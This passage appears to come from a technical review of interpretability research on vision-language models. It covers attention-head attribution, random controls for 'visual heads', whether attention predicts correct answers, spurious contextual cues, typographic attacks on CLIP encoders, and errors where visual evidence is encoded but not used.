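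In the real models, the linear fit explained over 77% of the variance on average. Kim and colleagues also ran the equivalent of insertion and deletion tests. Restoring heads in order of θ recovered 80% of the logit with fewer heads than restoring them at random, by attention weight or by single-head effect. Pushing the logit below 20% required blocking many more heads than recovering 80% did, and this gap widened in larger models. The models evidently have redundant routes from the image to the answer, so a short list of sufficient heads leaves out others that the model uses.

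The important heads were generally in the middle and later layers. Some mattered for most photographs and others for only a few, and they tended to be similar for similar objects. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the coefficients hardly changed when the researchers reworded the prompt in nine ways (average cosine similarity of at least 0.91) or used sketches and clip art. However, all ten prompts asked for the main object, so this does not show consistency across different questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may differ for reasoning or locating objects. They also used only photographs with correct answers, so the coefficients cannot show what changes when a model makes an error.

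The same regression can score image tokens. In the LLaVA models, only some of the tokens on the object contributed, and a few background tokens did too. CLIP's encoder can store information about the whole image in patches away from the object, as the shift test for sparse latents showed. A high score for a patch of sky may therefore reflect information about a dog elsewhere in the image, rather than the model using the sky as a cue.

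### Random controls for "visual heads"

Head attribution requires running the model many times. A cheaper approach ranks heads by how much attention they send to the part of the image that a question is about:

score(h) = average over examples of (1/|Q|) Σᵢ Σⱼ A(i,j)

A(i,j) is the head's attention from token i to image token j. The sum covers the tokens i in a chosen set Q and the image tokens j in the relevant region. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find*, varied the choices this formula leaves open. They combined two types of question, three choices of Q and two image collections to get twelve versions of the score. For each version, they took the 100 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, about 9% of the model's heads.

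The set of 100 heads depended most on the choice of Q. Two halves of the same data gave sets that shared 96 to 99 heads. A median of 84 heads stayed the same when the image collection changed, 55 when the type of question changed, and 49 when Q changed.

To test whether the model needs the heads, the researchers stopped them from attending to the image and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell on a four-way multiple-choice question. They subtracted the fall measured with an unrelated picture. As controls, they repeated the test on random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, and the resulting difference averaged within 0.004 of zero.

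| Question used to find the heads | Tokens in Q | Necessity, heads found on comics | Necessity, heads found on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is happening in a numbered panel | Last prompt token | −0.009 | −0.002 |
| What is happening in a numbered panel | Generated answer | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| What is happening in a numbered panel | Question | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| Find a named object | Last prompt token | 0.002 | −0.002 |
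| Find a named object | Generated answer | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Find a named object | Question | 0.116 | 0.126 |

Scores based on attention from the question's tokens predict that a set of heads is needed, especially when the question names an object, but scores based on attention from the last prompt token do not. The two best sets exceeded all 250 of their random controls by 17 to 19 standard deviations. Their corrected p-value of 0.048 is the lowest the design allows, because the smallest possible p-value with 250 random sets is 1/251, and correcting for twelve comparisons multiplies it by 12.

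The probability drops by about 12 percentage points, so these heads contribute to the prediction, but other components do too. The 100 heads that attend most to the image as a whole had a necessity of −0.002. This agrees with Kim and colleagues, who found no significant correlation between a head's attention to the image and its contribution.

The other common test is steering. Kadir and Sonntag forced the selected heads to attend to one cell of a four-picture grid and measured how much more likely the right answer became when that cell was the right one instead of a wrong one. None of the twelve selected sets did better than its random controls. Single random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing a selected set with only one of them, as the two 2026 studies behind these scores did, could make it appear either better or worse than random. The steering was very strong, and a pilot suggested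 that some of the selected sets stand out from random ones when it is weaker.

The necessity result also held in other models, with exceptions. In five more models, sets of heads found from question or answer tokens had larger effects than random controls, but each comparison used only one random set. In Qwen3.5-9B, one of the five, heads found from the last token were also needed.

The two studies found that image information enters the text at different places. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kim and colleagues kept about 98% of the logit when they let image information reach only the tokens that mark the start of the model's turn and the final token before the answer. Little went to the question. In Qwen3-VL-8B, blocking the best heads only at the question and its answer options did as much damage as blocking them everywhere, while blocking them at the last token did none. The multiple-choice format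 may explain the difference, because a model can compare each option with the picture as it processes the text. But the models and the selected heads also differ, so finding out would require running both tasks on one model.

### Whether attention predicts a correct answer

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation between correctness and two measures of attention, although attention maps are a popular check on single answers. The check assumes that a model's answer about a dog, for example, is probably right if the model attended to the dog. Across 3,090 questions put to LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, correctness had a correlation of 0.001 with the number of separate regions a model attended to and −0.012 with the spread of its attention. Using only the heads that contributed most to the logits raised R² to at most 0.08 in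 PaliGemma and to less than 0.01 in the other two models.

Attention still matters to the answer. Masking the 30% of image patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Masking a random 30% would show how much of each drop is due to the choice of patches.

The two findings are compatible, because a model can attend to the right part of an image and still misidentify what is there. In one example, PaliGemma's attention was tightly focused, yet it answered that a dog had no collar when the dog was wearing a red one. If attention is equally focused for right and wrong answers, its focus can't be used to tell them apart, even though both kinds of answer depend on attention. However, a stronger attention-based classifier, trained on the maps from all of LLaVA's layers, reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.725, so the maps contain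 some information about correctness.

Other signals predicted correctness better. The table shows the AUC (0.5 is chance) on POPE, a test with questions about whether named objects are in a picture.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and spread of attended regions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability the model gives its answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
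| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Classifier trained on internal vectors | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The values in the last row may be unreliable, because Mann and colleagues report exactly the same three values for LLaVA-Bench, a set of 90 open-ended questions, and this is unlikely to be chance. In another of their comparisons, a linear classifier on the last layer's vectors reached only 0.62. On two further question sets, the trained classifiers scored between 0.72 and 0.85 and beat the model's own answer probability in only three of six cases.

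Agreement among sampled answers is the better-supported signal, although it takes ten times the computation. When all ten answers agreed, they were correct 90.8% of the time. The remaining errors are the kind a strong spurious cue would produce by pushing every sample towards the same wrong answer.

### Objects reported because of their surroundings

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measures how much surroundings affect which objects models report. For each object, GPT-4 suggests things that often appear with it, such as a feeder for a bird or a road for a fire hydrant. An object detector ranks photographs by how clearly they show each suggested cue. The researchers then ask the model, in three wordings, whether the object is present, and compare its answers for photographs at the two ends of the ranking. They keep the cue with the largest difference. The table shows how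 often five models said an object was present in COCO photographs, averaged over objects.

| Model | Object and cue | Object, no cue | Cue, no object | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

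False reports are about 5 to 23 times as common with the cue as without it. These ratios are probably too high, because picking the largest of many differences favours cues that happened to do well on these photographs, and a fire hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or partly hidden. The differences did exceed a random baseline, so selection alone does not explain them. *Understanding and Evaluating Hallucinations in 3D Visual Language Models*, a 2025 study of models that process three-dimensional indoor scenes, similarly found more false reports of objects that often occur with others.

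To keep the surroundings fixed, Hosseini and colleagues deleted only the patches that showed the object. LLaVA still reported the object in 40.0% of COCO photographs with the cue and 16.4% of those without it, but never in a black image. But the deletion leaves a gap roughly in the object's shape, which may itself suggest the answer and could explain why these rates are higher than those in the table.

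Prompts did not remove the effect. When Qwen2-VL had to describe the picture first, false reports with the cue fell from 9.5% to 4.0%, but it also recognised fewer real objects without their cue (82.3%, down from 91.9%). When LLaVA was told to concentrate on key details and ignore misleading backgrounds, it recognised more real objects, but its false reports with the cue rose from 12.5% to 24.6%. Both prompts seem mainly to have changed how readily the model says yes.

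### Whether a fault in the encoder reaches the answer

Misleading writing in an image is a good test case because it is known to cause errors in CLIP's encoder. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed objects next to sticky notes, each with an unrelated handwritten word. They also made a version of each picture with the word covered. Every system had to choose between the object and the word. All four LLaVA models in the table use the encoder in the first row.

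| System | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, with text prompts | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA with Llama 3, 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |

The same encoder can therefore lead to very different error rates. The class token that CLIP scores against text may be dominated by the written word while the patch tokens that LLaVA receives still represent the object. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that larger language models are less affected by the written word, but the trend is uneven. The 13B model did no better than the 7B one, and Gemma 3 did worse at 12B than at 4B.

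An intervention in the encoder gives more direct evidence. In a paper related to the work on CLIP's text-reading heads, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, located such heads with random directions instead of a learned dictionary. For a direction u, they score patch j by

A(i,j) · (Vⱼ − Fᵢ)

where A(i,j) is the attention from token i to the patch, Vⱼ is how much of u the patch would pass on, and Fᵢ is the attention-weighted average of V over all patches. The score is high if the head attends to the patch and the patch has more of u than average. Heads with high scores on pasted words are the ones to suppress. Setting their output to zero in the encoders of several generative models substantially improved the models' answers about pictures with misleading writing. At least part of the error therefore starts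 in the encoder and travels through those heads to the answer.

Changing a single vision-encoder latent can change the text a model generates, at least when the latent is set to an extreme value. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) inserted a sparse autoencoder after the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B and fixed one latent at a time at 100. The generated text became more similar to the images that normally activate that latent.

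Other errors arise after the encoder. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) studied a task in which a line segment points to one of a row of dots. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's answers were off by an average of 4.2 or 5.6 positions, depending on the question, while a linear model fitted to the encoder's output was off by only about 0.7 positions. The line's angle was also still readable where the visual information enters the language model (R² = 0.981).

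In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models answer questions about an object's colour, material or shape wrongly even though their image tokens contain evidence for the right answer. They applied Logit Lens to the image tokens at every layer of the language model and checked whether words for the right answer ranked above the alternatives. To decide whether the evidence was present, they combined a classifier trained on these rankings with a check that the object itself was represented. This method found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

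Because the classifier makes mistakes, the researchers also derived a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the evidence is present. The classifier finds nothing either because it misses the evidence or because there is none. The second case alone therefore sets a minimum for how often it finds nothing:

P(none found) ≥ (1 − μ) · P(none found, given that none is present)

To estimate the last factor, they add noise to the object and count how often the classifier then finds nothing. They assume that this rate is no higher than it would be if the evidence were truly absent. Dividing by it gives

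μ ≥ 1 − P(none found) / P(none found with noise)

The bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. If the assumption holds, most of these errors come from failing to use visual information rather than failing to encode it.

A further experiment supports this, since increasing attention to the object corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of the others. However, the method reads image tokens inside the language model, so it does not isolate the encoder's contribution. "Yellow" might rank highly for an image token on a banana because the language model associates "banana" with "yellow", even if the encoder recorded no colour.

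A model's reliance on an object's surroundings is harder to trace to a particular component. Hosseini and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a vision encoder's averaged patch embeddings and found that the classifiers recognised objects less often when the usual cue was missing. The average gap was about 6 points, similar to Qwen2-VL's gap on the same dataset. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the bias exists in the encoder. But a linear classifier can learn to rely on a cue from its labelled photographs, as the ImageNet comparisons showed, so the gap may partly come from this training. Suppressing the encoder's latents for roads and checking whether the generative model still reports absent fire hydrants would test the encoder's role directly.

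### What outsiders can test in closed models

Outsiders cannot block heads, read image tokens or change latents in closed models, because these methods require weights and internal activations that the developers do not share. Researchers can still change the image and compare the answers, withhold the image, or measure agreement among repeated answers. By changing images, Westerhoff and colleagues found that a handwritten word in the image lowered accuracy by 2.7 points for GPT-4o and 8.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.

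Such tests can show that a cue affects the output but not where the effect arises. GPT-4o-mini recognised COCO objects 20.4 points less often without their usual cue, and the cause could lie in its encoder, its language model or the connection between them. Most of the internal studies described here used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the largest had 32 billion. Only the developers of the largest closed models can check whether the same heads and failures occur in them.
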